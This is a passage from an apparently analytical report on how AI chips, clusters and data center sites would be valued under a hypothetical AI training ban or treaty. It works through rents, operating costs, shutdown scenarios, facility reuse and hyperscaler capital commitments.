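The 25% annual decline is an assumption, and Ornn's published price estimates suggest that it should differ by chip. They price a three-year H100 rental at 68% of the one-month price, compared with 84% for the A100 and 51% for the H200. Applying the H100's ratio to $2.75 gives a steady rent of $1.88 and a value of $21,700. Ornn's estimates assume no ban, and if a treaty stopped better chips from arriving, the constant-rent column might be more accurate. CME's planned futures would be better evidence, and they would cover all three years if they have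 monthly expiries up to 36 months ahead, as CloudZero reports.

Hours sold could fall along with rents. If the owner of the H100 renting at $1.375 an hour found customers for only 40% of the year, instead of the assumed 70%, the constant-rent value would drop from $14,400 to $8,200. The 70% assumption is close to the 71% utilization in Epoch AI's cost model of a large AI data center, but that figure measures electricity use, which can include power drawn by chips that are earning nothing.

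The discount rate depends on who owns the chip. CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership* puts the cost of capital at 5 to 10% for hyperscalers and 20% for a medium-sized company, and SemiAnalysis once used debt at 13% interest for a weak buyer of H100 servers. The choice has a limited effect because the income arrives within three years. Raising the rate from 8% to 20% lowers the no-ban value from $37,100 to $30,400, less than a 20% fall in rent would.

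The number of years left matters much more if rents stay constant than if they decline. Two more years would add $17,300 to the no-ban value with constant rents, but $4,600 with declining rents. A valuer who assumes both a long life and a steady rent is therefore relying twice on the same optimistic assumption. Residual value is usually small by comparison. Selling a chip for $2,000 after three years would add $1,400 to its value today, and under the MIRI draft's rules on scrap the chip might fetch nothing.

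### Checking the cash cost of an H100

The $0.40 cash cost is an estimate for the A100, which has a power limit of 400 watts, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The H100's limit is 700 watts, so the figure needs checking.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, allows $0.25 an hour for staff, networking and maintenance. He prices electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour and adds 30% for cooling and other losses. The total is about $0.32 an hour for an H100, but he counts only the chip's own power. Lyceum notes that Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per GPU.

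An owner who houses the cluster in someone else's data center also has to pay rent. JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (2026) gives an average of $156 a month per kilowatt, excluding electricity, for halls of 5 to 20 megawatts. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need a hall of about that size.

| Cost per H100-hour | Building already paid for | Rented hall |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.13 | $0.13 |
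| Space | none | $0.27 |
| Staff, networking and maintenance | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Total | $0.38 | $0.65 |

The electricity figure is probably high, since servers rarely draw their maximum. A Lenovo estimate quoted by Lyceum would come to only about $0.06 per GPU at Matsuoka's electricity price. The space figure is probably low for a new lease, since *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026) reports that rents for data center space have been rising by 9% a year.

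As a rough check, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the full cost of owning an H100 at $1.17 an hour for a hyperscaler. An H100 server with its networking and storage costs about $250,000, according to *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025). Spread over five years of continuous use, that is $0.71 per GPU-hour, which leaves $0.46 of the $1.17 for both running costs and the return on capital.

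A cash cost of $0.40 is therefore reasonable for an H100 in a building its owner has already paid for, but too low for one in a rented hall. At $0.65, the constant-rent value without a ban would be $30,900 instead of $34,600, and after an 80% fall in rent the chip's owner would lose money on every hour sold.

*Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper on inference costs, gives $0.14 an hour for power and maintenance on an A800, a version of the A100 made for China. That figure can easily mislead because it leaves out the server, the network and all labor.

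### Converting a training cluster to inference

What a training cluster's H100s can earn from inference depends mostly on the size of the model and how quickly users expect answers.

A chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory to produce each token, so inference often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read 3.35 terabytes a second. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, needs about 750 gigabytes before it handles any users' text. Matsuoka calculates that one copy would need about ten H100s or three of Nvidia's newer GB300s. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (*Joules-to-GDP*, 2026) found that the model did not fit on their eight-H100 server and ran it on eight H200s instead.

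The H100 is least competitive at serving large models at high speed. In SemiAnalysis' tests with DeepSeek R1, at 54 tokens a second for each user, a million tokens cost $0.59 on H100s and $0.082 on GB200s, including the cost of the hardware. At 100 tokens a second, the gap grew from sevenfold to twentyfold. Even at the slower speed, an H100's owner could match the GB200's price only by charging about $0.16 an hour, well below the chip's cash cost.

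Much of that disadvantage comes from memory. With shorter prompts and a speed of just under 100 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis measured a cost of $13.90 per million tokens on the H100 and $2.23 on the H200, which has larger and faster memory.

Smaller models suit older chips much better. In Cao and colleagues' tests with a 70-billion-parameter model, eight B200s produced only 1.9 times as many tokens as eight H100s, even though the B200s ran newer software. Ornn estimates that gpt-oss-120b, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, costs $0.29 per million output tokens to run on rented A100s and $0.64 on H100s under ordinary conditions. The two estimates come from different test setups, so the A100's cost advantage may be exaggerated.

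Even weaker cards can compete when customers accept slower responses. *inference-fleet-sim* (2026) simulated serving one workload with either 19 A10Gs, which are small, cheap data center GPUs, for $168,000 a year or six H100s for $211,000. The slowest 1% of requests waited at least 155 to 335 milliseconds for a first token on the A10Gs, compared with at least 26 milliseconds on the H100s.

A valuer should therefore ask which models the cluster's likely customers run. If those models are large, H100 rents could fall more than the market average once a ban frees GB200s from training.

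#### The network, software and location

Patel and Nishball put the cost of an H100 server at $250,000, including $60,000 for networking, storage and other items outside the server. For a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, those outside items come to $75 million. Under the income method, any of them that inference does not need have no value unless the owner can sell them.

Converting the software mainly means splitting one big machine into many small ones. Zeinali and colleagues ran the same 27-billion-parameter model on one H100 and on eight. The eight finished only 22% sooner and used 3.2 times as much energy, so an owner would do better to run a separate copy on each chip. The owner also needs enough customers to keep those copies busy. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of a million output tokens on identical H100s ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on their load.

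CBRE's *State of the Market* forecasts that inference and other work that needs fast responses will move toward sites of 25 to 75 megawatts near users and business districts. The owner of a remote training site may therefore have to accept a lower rent or sell fewer hours.

Monitoring that cost an extra $0.05 an hour would lower the value of each H100 by about $700. A tight cap on bandwidth between chips could lower it much more.

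### When switching off is cheaper than running

At a cash cost of $0.40, rent would have to fall by 85% from $2.75 before the owner lost money on each hour sold. This assumes that costs stop when the chip has no customer, which is rarely true. Staff and space cost the same whether or not the chip is rented, and an idle H100 still draws about 300 watts, according to *The 1/W Law* (2026).

If the owner pays $0.40 for every hour of the year but sells only 70% of those hours, the rent must be at least $0.57 an hour to cover the cost. The H100 renting for $0.55 would then lose about $130 a year, and the owner would do better to switch it off. Its $2,200 value depends entirely on assuming that unsold hours cost nothing.

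Only costs the owner can avoid should affect the decision to switch off. In the rented hall, all $0.65 is avoidable when the lease comes up for renewal, so the owner needs a rent of $0.93 to stay. During the lease, the $0.27 for space is due either way. CBRE reports that more landlords are also charging tenants for at least 60 to 85% of their reserved power, whether or not they use it. With a 75% minimum, switching off saves only about $0.28 an hour, and the owner should keep running at any rent above $0.40. H100s could therefore stay in service for a year or two at rents too low to justify a new lease, which would hold down rents for everyone else.

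Matsuoka calculates that an H100 in a site with no spare power is worth keeping only while it could earn between about $0.32 and $0.66 an hour. He sets the upper limit at the point where the operator should replace the H100 with Nvidia's later Rubin chip, assuming that memory prices return to normal.

### What a powered-off chip is worth

A chip that the law requires its owner to switch off has value only if it may run again. Let p be the probability that it reopens after T years, and V_T its income value on that date:

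V = p × V_T/(1 + d)^T − present value of storage costs

The table starts from the H100 whose first-year rent would be $1.375 under a ban. It assumes that market rents keep falling by 25% a year during the shutdown and that the chip does not wear out in storage, so it still has three years of work left when the cluster reopens. The last column also assumes a 50% chance of reopening and an invented storage cost of $200 a year.

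| Length of shutdown | Rent on reopening | Value on reopening | Value today if reopening is certain | Value today at even odds, after storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.03 | $6,100 | $5,400 | $2,500 |
| 2 years | $0.77 | $3,100 | $2,500 | $900 |
| 3 years | $0.58 | $1,200 | $800 | less than zero |
| 5 years | $0.33 | nothing | nothing | less than zero |

The chip would have been worth $10,100 without the shutdown. A two-year shutdown cuts that by three-quarters even if the owner is sure of reopening, mostly because rents fall in the meantime. After five years, the rent no longer covers the cash cost, so the probability of reopening no longer matters.

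A ban that also stopped the development of better chips could change this result. If the rent stayed at $1.375, a 50% chance of reopening after five years would be worth about $3,400 after storage. The owner would also need Nvidia to still support the chip's software and the rest of the server to still work. Cao and colleagues had to replace five processors and two network cards in their second-hand cluster over a year of use.

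Storing an idle H100 is cheap only in a warehouse. Keeping it in a rented data hall would cost about $2,400 a year for space, plus $700 to $1,000 under a minimum power charge. That total exceeds the value of a 50 percent chance of reopening after one year. An owner who could end the lease should move the chips to a warehouse or scrap them, if inspectors allowed it.

The owner's option to leave a chip off if the rent is too low also has some value. Suppose that after one year the rent is equally likely to be $1.03 or $0.20. At $1.03 the chip is worth $6,100, and at $0.20 the owner leaves it off and loses nothing more, so its average value is about $3,000. A valuer who used the average rent of $0.62 would get only $1,500.

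### A cluster of 10,000 H100s in each legal state

The examples below apply the method to a whole cluster, using a 12% discount rate, three years of operation and rents that decline by 25% a year. The simple supply-and-demand model gives a 30% fall in rent when a ban releases 30% of capacity and the elasticity is 1. The hours, monitoring costs and conversion costs are invented. Conversion costs include income lost during conversion.

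| Per H100 | No ban | Free for any other use | Monitored permitted use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year rent | $2.75 | $1.925 | $1.925 |
| Hours sold a year | 6,132 | 6,132 | 5,256 |
| Cash cost per hour | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.45 |
| Conversion cost | none | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Income value | $26,000 | $15,400 | $12,000 |

Suppose a powered-off cluster has an even chance of reopening under monitoring after two years, and the owner pays for conversion only if it reopens. Each chip is then worth about $1,100 today.

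The next table compares these income values with the other two measures. Resale values are what the owner would receive after commission and removal costs, based on the $18,500 that a used H100 fetched in March 2026. The figures under a ban also include the 25% discount assumed earlier for an orderly sale.

| Legal state | Income value | Resale value | Book value before any write-down |
|---|---|---|---|
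| No ban | $260 million | $166 million | $167 million |
| Free for any other use | $154 million | $122 million | $167 million |
| Monitored permitted use only | $120 million | $122 million | $167 million |
| Powered off, even chance of reopening | $11 million | unlikely to exceed $11 million | $167 million |
| Destroyed | nothing | nothing | $167 million |

#### Reconciling the three values

A valuer should first check that all three figures cover the same equipment, which they do not here. The resale price is for bare GPUs, while the income and book values include the servers and their share of the network. In the case without a ban, part of the $94 million gap between the income and resale values comes from this difference in equipment, and part reflects the work of running the cluster and finding customers.

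The valuer can then calculate the first-year rent at which keeping a chip is worth as much as selling it. Selling in the free state brings in $12,200 per chip, and keeping the chip is worth the same if the rent is $1.65, or 40% below $2.75. An owner who expects a smaller fall is better off keeping the cluster, and one who expects a larger fall is better off selling. This comparison is more useful than an average of the two values, because the owner cannot both keep and sell the cluster.

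In the monitored state, the resale value is slightly higher than the income value, which should make a valuer suspicious. A lawful buyer would face the same rents and inspections, and would also have to pay for shipping and installation. Unless the buyer had better customers or cheaper power, the assumed 25% discount was probably too small.

Book value is the same in every row because nobody has tested it for impairment. Under US rules, the free cluster would pass the test because its undiscounted income of $189 million exceeds its book value, even though its discounted income is $13 million below book value. The monitored cluster would fail because it would bring in $148 million before discounting, which is less than its book value. Differences in monitoring and hours sold could therefore determine whether investors see a loss.

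### Common errors

The table shows how some common mistakes change the estimated value of one H100. The first three rows use the constant-rent case after a 50% fall.

| Error | Correct value | Value with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Deducting the full ownership cost of $1.17 an hour instead of the cash cost | $14,400 | $3,000 |
| Counting every hour of the year as sold | $14,400 | $20,500 |
| Halving the rent because of a ban, then raising the discount rate to 30% for the same reason | $14,400 | $10,900 |
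| Keeping the rent constant when it is expected to fall 25% a year | $10,100 | $14,400 |
| Running the chip in a year when it loses money, after an 80% fall | $900 | $500 |
| Averaging possible rents before deciding whether to switch the chip on | $3,000 | $1,500 |

Deducting the full ownership cost is the most damaging mistake in the table. The $1.17 includes the purchase price, which the owner has already spent and cannot recover by switching the chip off. An appraiser who makes this mistake will recommend scrapping hardware that still earns close to $6,000 a year. The opposite error, leaving out staff and space, is hard to notice when rents are high. It becomes visible only when a forecast shows chips running profitably at $0.20 an hour.

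If the owner rents the chip out for three years, only the resale price at the end of that period should be added to the income, because the owner can't also sell the chip today. Valuers sometimes add today's resale price instead. For the H100 after a 50% fall in rent, that would give $14,400 plus $18,500, or $32,900, nearly as much as the chip was worth before the ban.

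## Valuing the building, power and cooling

The income method treats the hall around a cluster as a cost, but to its owner the hall is an asset with its own market. A data center combines servers that become obsolete in a few years with buildings that last for decades and land that doesn't wear out. These parts also differ in how many possible users they have besides AI companies. Applying one percentage loss to a whole site would probably overstate the loss on the land and understate the loss on the chips.

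### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, current to December 2026, uses a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, meaning the power available to the computing equipment. Servers and networking make up $26 billion of that, and the facility, land and utility works the other $12 billion. The cost per gigawatt of total facility power is lower, about $30 billion, because cooling and other overheads use some of that power. Valuers should check whether a quoted price per gigawatt refers to IT power or total facility power.

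Other estimates differ by more than that. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), the research firm Bernstein estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia has given $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein thinks Nvidia had more expensive future chips in mind.

The table divides Epoch AI's $38 billion into parts. The networking share follows Bernstein's proportions. The shares for electrical plant and cooling come from IB Interview Questions, a website for training bankers, and the figure for land and grid connection is a rough estimate.

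| Part | Cost per gigawatt | Accounting life | Other possible users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $20 billion | 5–6 years | Inference and other permitted computing |
| Networking | $6 billion | 5–6 years | Inference, for part of it |
| Electrical plant | $5.4 billion | up to 25 years | Other data centers, factories and utilities |
| Cooling | $2.1 billion | up to 25 years | Data centers with similar racks |
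| Building, fees and contingency | $3.5 billion | 25–30 years | Inference, ordinary cloud computing, or storage at a much lower rent |
| Land and grid connection | $1.0 billion | none for land | Any large user of electricity |

The useful lives for buildings and plant come from Meta's annual report for 2023, which gives 25 to 30 years for buildings and up to 25 for "equipment and other". The electrical figure is the least certain. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* reports that the property firm Cushman & Wakefield puts power infrastructure at 21% of construction cost, which would be only $2.5 billion. Published construction costs also differ in what they include. KPMG's, for example, leave out substations, fiber connections and the fitting-out of tenants' halls.

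As a site ages, the facility accounts for a larger share of its book value. After three years, servers and networking depreciated over six years would have a book value of $13 billion. The facility, depreciated over 25 years except for the land and connection, would have a book value of about $10.7 billion. Its share of the total would have risen from 32% to 45%.

Electrical equipment may be worth removing and selling. According to CRE Daily, buyers wait 68 to 113 weeks for some transformers and 60 to 100 weeks for generators, and the price of switchgear rose 60% between December 2021 and early 2026. Data centers cause much of this shortage, so prices would fall if a ban stopped their construction. Utilities and factories would still need transformers, however.

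### Why a power connection may hold its value

Manufacturers can make more chips much faster than utilities can connect large sites, and a grid connection does not become obsolete when a better chip comes out. Area Development cites the property firm CBRE's finding that waits of two to four years for a grid connection are common in core US markets. Finished space is scarce too, with vacancy in the main markets falling to 1.4% in the first half of 2026 (Vincent 2026, *CBRE*).

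*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model to estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt US data center about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value, more than the $441 million it would lose if its electricity price doubled. By this estimate, an early connection that made a site ready a year sooner would be worth up to $5.5 million per megawatt to a developer.

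Actual land prices are far lower but have risen quickly. Land with power in the main US markets averaged $584,000 per megawatt in 2026, according to Cushman & Wakefield figures cited by IB Interview Questions. CoStar News' *Prices for land with power access jump 51%* (2026) reports that Google and Meta were among the buyers paying the most. Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026) reports that prices for sites with and without power are diverging sharply. These averages are based on few sales. Only 16 data center parcels sold in the first quarter of 2026, for $3.3 billion in total, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Site Demand Fuels Surging US Land Prices*.

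This evidence is limited because most of the buyers want power for AI. The cost of a year's delay is mainly lost income from chips, so it would shrink if a ban lowered rents. If only the 2026 price rise were reversed, land with power would fall to about $387,000 per megawatt. But even at $584,000, land is only 1.5% of the cost of a fully equipped site. The power connection matters more for the rent the owner can charge for a finished hall.

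#### What bitcoin mines sold for

Bitcoin mines offer a partial test because they are powered sites whose original use became less attractive. Applied Digital sold a 200-megawatt mining site in Texas, finished in 2023 beside a wind farm, for $97.3 million, or about $490,000 per megawatt. The buyer, Marathon Digital, was already a customer there and mines bitcoin itself, so the price probably reflects the site's value for mining, not for conversion to AI.

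That price suggests a low minimum value for an AI data center with no better use. At $490,000 per megawatt, its owner would recover about 4% of the $12 million per megawatt spent on the facility and land. Even that recovery may be optimistic. CARNM, a commercial realtors' association in New Mexico, noted that bitcoin had dropped to around $70,000, below the cost of mining it.

Conversions to AI have attracted much higher offers. In July 2025, CoreWeave offered about $9 billion in shares for Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune later reported that some shareholders objected that this was too little. The offer was for the whole company, including its contracts and debts, so it does not give a price for power alone. CARNM warns that some sites are unsuitable for AI and some owners cannot afford the conversion, so not every mine could attract such an offer.

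The sales of mining sites therefore support only part of the argument that scarce power holds its value. They show that a power connection can outlast the machines it was built for. But these sites became valuable because AI companies would pay more than miners, and a ban would push some sites toward users who pay less. The connection would hold its value best where inference providers, ordinary cloud companies or factories were already waiting for power.

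### What limits reuse

A hall built for AI servers may have more power than an ordinary tenant can use. Bernstein's figures of $5.9 million per rack and $35 billion per gigawatt imply about 170 kilowatts for each rack. If a cloud company installed 10-kilowatt racks in the same positions, it would use 6% of the power. It could fit more racks into some halls, but it would usually run out of floor space before it used all the power. Inference on recent chips would match the hall's power density much more closely.

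Liquid cooling creates a similar problem. The pipes, pumps and connectors may suit only one rack design, and an ordinary tenant would probably need more air cooling. JLL estimates that liquid cooling adds 10% to construction costs, or about $1.2 million per megawatt if construction costs $12 million per megawatt. Losing that whole premium would be tolerable, but refitting could cost more, particularly if the owner had to replace pipes throughout the building.

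Location could matter more than either. A remote site has fewer possible tenants, and the empty data centers in remote parts of China show how hard finding tenants can be. It is even harder if on-site gas turbines are the main source of power, because the owner then has no grid connection to offer. The turbines could be sold while utilities are short of them. Using them to supply the grid instead would require fuel cheap enough to make the electricity worth selling, and a connection that can carry power out.

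#### Leases with one tenant

When a single tenant rents a whole site, the lease may be worth more than the building. A rich tenant with ten years left on its lease must usually keep paying rent even if a ban idles its chips, so the tenant bears the loss. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* notes that some landlords have leased large amounts of space to companies without investment-grade credit ratings, while others serve only the largest technology companies. After a ban, identical buildings could therefore have very different values depending on who rents them.

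If the tenant failed, the landlord would have to estimate how long the building would stand empty and what the next tenant would pay. Meta made similar estimates as a tenant when it gave up offices in 2022 and 2023. It valued the leases using the expected time without a subtenant, the rent a subtenant would likely pay and a discount rate for the risk.

#### Approved sites under a treaty

A treaty could also raise the value of some buildings. The notes at If Anyone Builds It say that monitored facilities might need more capacity to take in chips from smaller clusters. The facilities' owners could then charge other chip owners who were legally required to rent space. The gain would depend on how many chips moved, since many large data centers would have space no longer used for training.

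According to the same notes, countries should avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated ordinary chips, because mixing them could make monitoring harder, though this separation is not strictly necessary. If inspectors required it, an owner could not fill the empty half of an AI site with ordinary cloud servers and might have to choose one use for the whole building.

### Unfinished sites

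The value of a half-built site depends on what it will be worth when complete, how much it will cost to finish and how long that will take. The money already spent is irrelevant to whether the owner should finish it, although it determines how large a loss the owner reports.

Suppose a ban passes after a company has spent $600 million on a 100-megawatt facility but before it has bought any servers. All the figures below are invented. The last column discounts the completed value at 10% a year and assumes the owner pays the remaining construction cost now.

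| Choice | Value when complete | Time needed | Remaining cost | Worth today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish as planned | $900 million | 1 year | $600 million | $218 million |
| Redesign for more kinds of tenant | $1,150 million | 2 years | $700 million | $250 million |
| Abandon and sell as it stands | none | none | none | $120 million |

The owner should redesign, although it will still have lost $350 million of the $600 million. If redesign were impossible, finishing the site would be better than abandoning it as long as the completed site was worth more than $792 million.

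Owners of unfinished sites may have less at risk than the full planned cost, because chips usually arrive at the end of construction, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note. At Epoch AI's prices, an owner halfway through building the facility, with no servers yet, would have spent about $6 billion per gigawatt, or 16% of the full cost. Contracts to buy chips could increase the amount at risk, since chips with fixed delivery dates might arrive at a site that no longer had a use for them.

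A site can keep its value after construction halts. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025, which Epoch AI reads as a sign of delay. Before treating a halted site as abandoned, a valuer should ask whether the owner has canceled its equipment orders and given up its power.

#### Meta's canceled data centers

Meta made this choice on a large scale in late 2022. It recorded $1.341 billion in charges for abandoning data center assets, canceled several projects and moved to a cheaper design that could run both AI and other work (Meta, 2023). The charges were about 4% of its 2022 capital expenditures.

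In 2023, Meta recorded a credit of $224 million on these projects, which its annual report attributes to changes in the estimates behind the earlier charge. That reduced the net cost to $1.117 billion, so the first estimate was 20% too high. Cancellations probably cost less, or salvage brought in more, than Meta had expected. Meta's restructuring totals, $4.61 billion for 2022 and $3.45 billion for 2023, mostly cover offices and layoffs.

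The redesign appears to have been worth the charge. Meta cut its forecast of 2023 capital expenditure by about $4 billion, citing lower spending on data center construction. Some of that spending was only delayed, because Meta planned to increase construction again using the new design (Meta, 2024). Meta could cancel buildings cheaply because it still wanted data centers and had a better way to build them. After a ban, an owner might have neither advantage and could be trying to sell unfinished sites at the same time as its competitors.

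### The cost of keeping a site idle

The owner of an idle data center still pays for guards, insurance, repairs and property tax, and may owe the utility for unused power. *Terrestrial Non-Energy Operating Expenditure*, an anonymous compilation, puts all costs except electricity and capital at $500 to $1,100 a year per kilowatt of IT capacity for an operating site. An idle site with fewer staff should cost less.

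Minimum power payments could be the largest item. Epoch AI's model of a 1-gigawatt site uses an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, 100 megawatts running all year would cost $73 million. If the contract required payment for 60% of that, the owner would owe $44 million for an empty building. Adding $25 million for everything else, half the low end of the anonymous estimate, brings the total to $69 million a year.

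Suppose the facility is worth $1.2 billion when open and would be worth the same after a two-year shutdown. At an 8% discount rate and after holding costs, it is worth about $906 million today, a loss of about a quarter. A similar shutdown cut the value of an H100 by three-quarters, even when reopening was certain. The building loses a smaller share of its value because the rent it can charge need not fall while it is closed.

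Closing a site could also cost the owner its tax incentives if they depended on jobs or investment that the site no longer provided. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that losing typical state incentives would cost a 100-megawatt data center $338 million over its life. An owner should check its incentive agreements and power contract before deciding that waiting is cheap.

### A site that loses less than its servers

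The cluster of 10,000 H100s valued earlier needs a 12.75-megawatt hall. Its income value of $260 million without a ban assumed that the owner had already paid for the building, so part of that value comes from the hall. Adding the building's value would count this part twice. To avoid that, the valuer should first subtract a market rent for the space from the cluster's income.

Paying the average hall rent of $156 a month per kilowatt lowers the value of the servers and networking to $203 million. The hall earns $23.9 million a year in rent, or $14.3 million after operating costs of $750 per kilowatt a year, the central estimate in the anonymous compilation. An investor who wanted an 8% return would pay $179 million for that income. That is $14 million per megawatt, at the low end of CBRE's $14 million to $16 million range for construction costs.

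The table assumes that a ban halves the chips' rents, which then fall by 25% a year, the same rate as without a ban.

| | No ban | Ban, hall rents hold | Ban, hall rents fall 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $203 million | $44 million | $55 million |
| Building, power, cooling and land | $179 million | $179 million | $119 million |
| Whole site | $382 million | $223 million | $174 million |
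| Loss on the whole site | none | 42% | 54% |

If hall rents stay the same, the servers and networking lose 78% of their value and the site loses 42%. By the third year the chips no longer earn enough to pay for their space, so the owner removes them and rents the hall to someone else. If rents fall by 20%, the chips are worth slightly more because their space is cheaper. But the facility loses a third of its value because its running costs don't fall with the rent.

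Both results depend on finding another tenant. On a remote site where nobody else wanted the hall, the chips and the building together would be worth about $78 million, plus whatever the land and equipment could be sold for after three years. Excluding those sale proceeds, the loss on the whole site would be 80%.

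## Adding up the capital at risk across the industry

An industry-wide estimate has to start from what companies publish, mainly their capital expenditure and their notes on future commitments. Headline totals often combine money already spent, signed contracts and non-binding plans. A ban would affect each differently. It could strand hardware already running, but it would stop some planned purchases before anyone lost money on them.

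### Money already spent

In October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion on capital expenditure that year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the figures from their quarterly results. The 2025 figures in the table below are calculated backward from its growth rates, and Microsoft's 2025 figure is the total minus the other three companies' figures.

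| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $36 billion | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $24 billion | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $19 billion | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $35 billion | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | $114 billion | $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

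The total for the third quarter of 2026 was 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024, so they spent about $250 billion in 2024. Alphabet's spending is a rough guide to the total for 2025. Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, reports that Alphabet spent $63.6 billion in the first nine months of that year, or about 2.65 times its third-quarter figure. If the other three followed the same pattern and fourth-quarter spending matched the third quarter's, the four companies spent about $415 billion in 2025. The worked example below uses a more cautious $380 billion.

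The 2026 figure is still partly a forecast. By the end of September the four had spent a little over $515 billion, which left $205 billion to $225 billion for the last three months. Microsoft had just cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late, so the cut doesn't suggest that it wanted less capacity.

These totals also include spending unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion (65%) of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending in the third quarter, and much of the rest went to the retail business. Companies also define capital expenditure differently. Meta, for example, includes principal payments on finance leases.

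#### Other owners

Figures for other companies are less complete. Gartner, a research firm, expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026). If that forecast is right, the four companies account for roughly three-quarters of the total, or somewhat less after excluding what they spend on warehouses and offices.

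Chip ownership is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the same four companies and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Neoclouds, Chinese companies, xAI and everyone else owned the rest. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10% of the capacity sold since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. A ban in the United States alone would therefore cover most of the hardware, though some chips in American data centers belong to foreign companies or serve foreign customers.

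xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at its two Colossus sites in Memphis at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. At $31,250 for each H100 with its share of the server and network, they would have cost about $17 billion. That is probably too high, because newer chips supply the same capacity for less.

### Contracts signed

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also promised to spend more than $3 trillion in future years. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Bloomberg tally that divides the total into $1.3 trillion of leases that have not yet begun and $1.9 trillion of other orders. The table gives the companies' own figures. The entries for Microsoft and Oracle are the totals minus the other companies' figures, so the entry for orders could be wrong by tens of billions of dollars.

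| Company | Leases not yet begun | Other commitments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $131 billion | $924 billion | $1,055 billion |
| Meta | $356 billion | $455 billion | $810 billion |
| Amazon | $165 billion | $254 billion | $419 billion |
| Microsoft and Oracle | $653 billion | about $270 billion | about $920 billion |
| Total | $1,304 billion | about $1,900 billion | about $3,200 billion |

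Alphabet's total is often given as $1.08 trillion because its finance chief counted about $21 billion of other obligations along with the leases. Alphabet has also promised up to $98.5 billion in backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). It would pay these only if the other companies didn't, but a ban might make several of them default at once.

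The companies calculate their totals differently. When a contract's price or volume can vary, Alphabet counts the maximum it could owe, while Meta and Amazon count the minimum. Alphabet includes ordinary purchase orders, and Amazon leaves out those it can generally cancel. Some of the money is for things a training ban would not affect. 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026) mentions consumer devices at Meta and content licenses at Alphabet and Amazon, and notes that Microsoft's orders date from June, three months before most of the other figures.

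The commitments are growing so fast that the date of a ban could matter more than these differences. Meta had $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet begun at the end of March 2026, according to its note on *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). Six months later, that amount had almost doubled.

#### How much the companies could avoid

A signed lease costs the tenant nothing until the landlord hands over the building. US accounting rules also keep the lease off the tenant's balance sheet until then (Sean 2026, *Leases Not Yet Commenced*). Meta's leases that have not yet begun are due to start between late 2026 and 2036, and Microsoft's between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2034. A landlord that had not started building when a ban passed might be glad to cancel, particularly if it could not borrow the money to build, but one with a nearly finished hall would probably insist on the rent.

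Oracle has less room than most companies to absorb losses. In August 2026 it had $260 billion of leases that had not begun, nearly seven times the lease liabilities on its balance sheet, according to 中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026). The leases run 15 to 19 years. Oracle has warned that they may not match its customers' contracts, so it could owe rent on space after the customers leave.

Purchase commitments vary more in how easily they can be canceled. About $122 billion of Alphabet's $924 billion consists mainly of open orders, which are probably the easiest to cancel. Its energy contracts run for up to 26 years and usually require a minimum payment or a substantial termination fee. Meta describes its $455 billion as non-cancelable. Outside that total, it has up to $14.7 billion of cloud commitments that shrink if the provider sells the capacity to someone else.

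The buyers could try to renegotiate most of their commitments before they fell due. Alphabet owes $213 billion of its purchase commitments within 12 months. Between October 2026 and the end of 2027, Meta owes $167 billion and Amazon owes $78 billion for property and equipment. Together that is about 30% of the three companies' commitments of these kinds. For the rest, suppliers might accept a fee if the alternative was years of disputes with their largest customers.

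What buyers would still owe also depends on the wording of the ban. A law that forbade large training runs would not stop a manufacturer from delivering chips, so a buyer would have trouble arguing that the law released it from the contract. A treaty that capped chip production might stop delivery. Alphabet would then presumably owe nothing for chips that could not legally be made, because its commitments depend on the other side performing.

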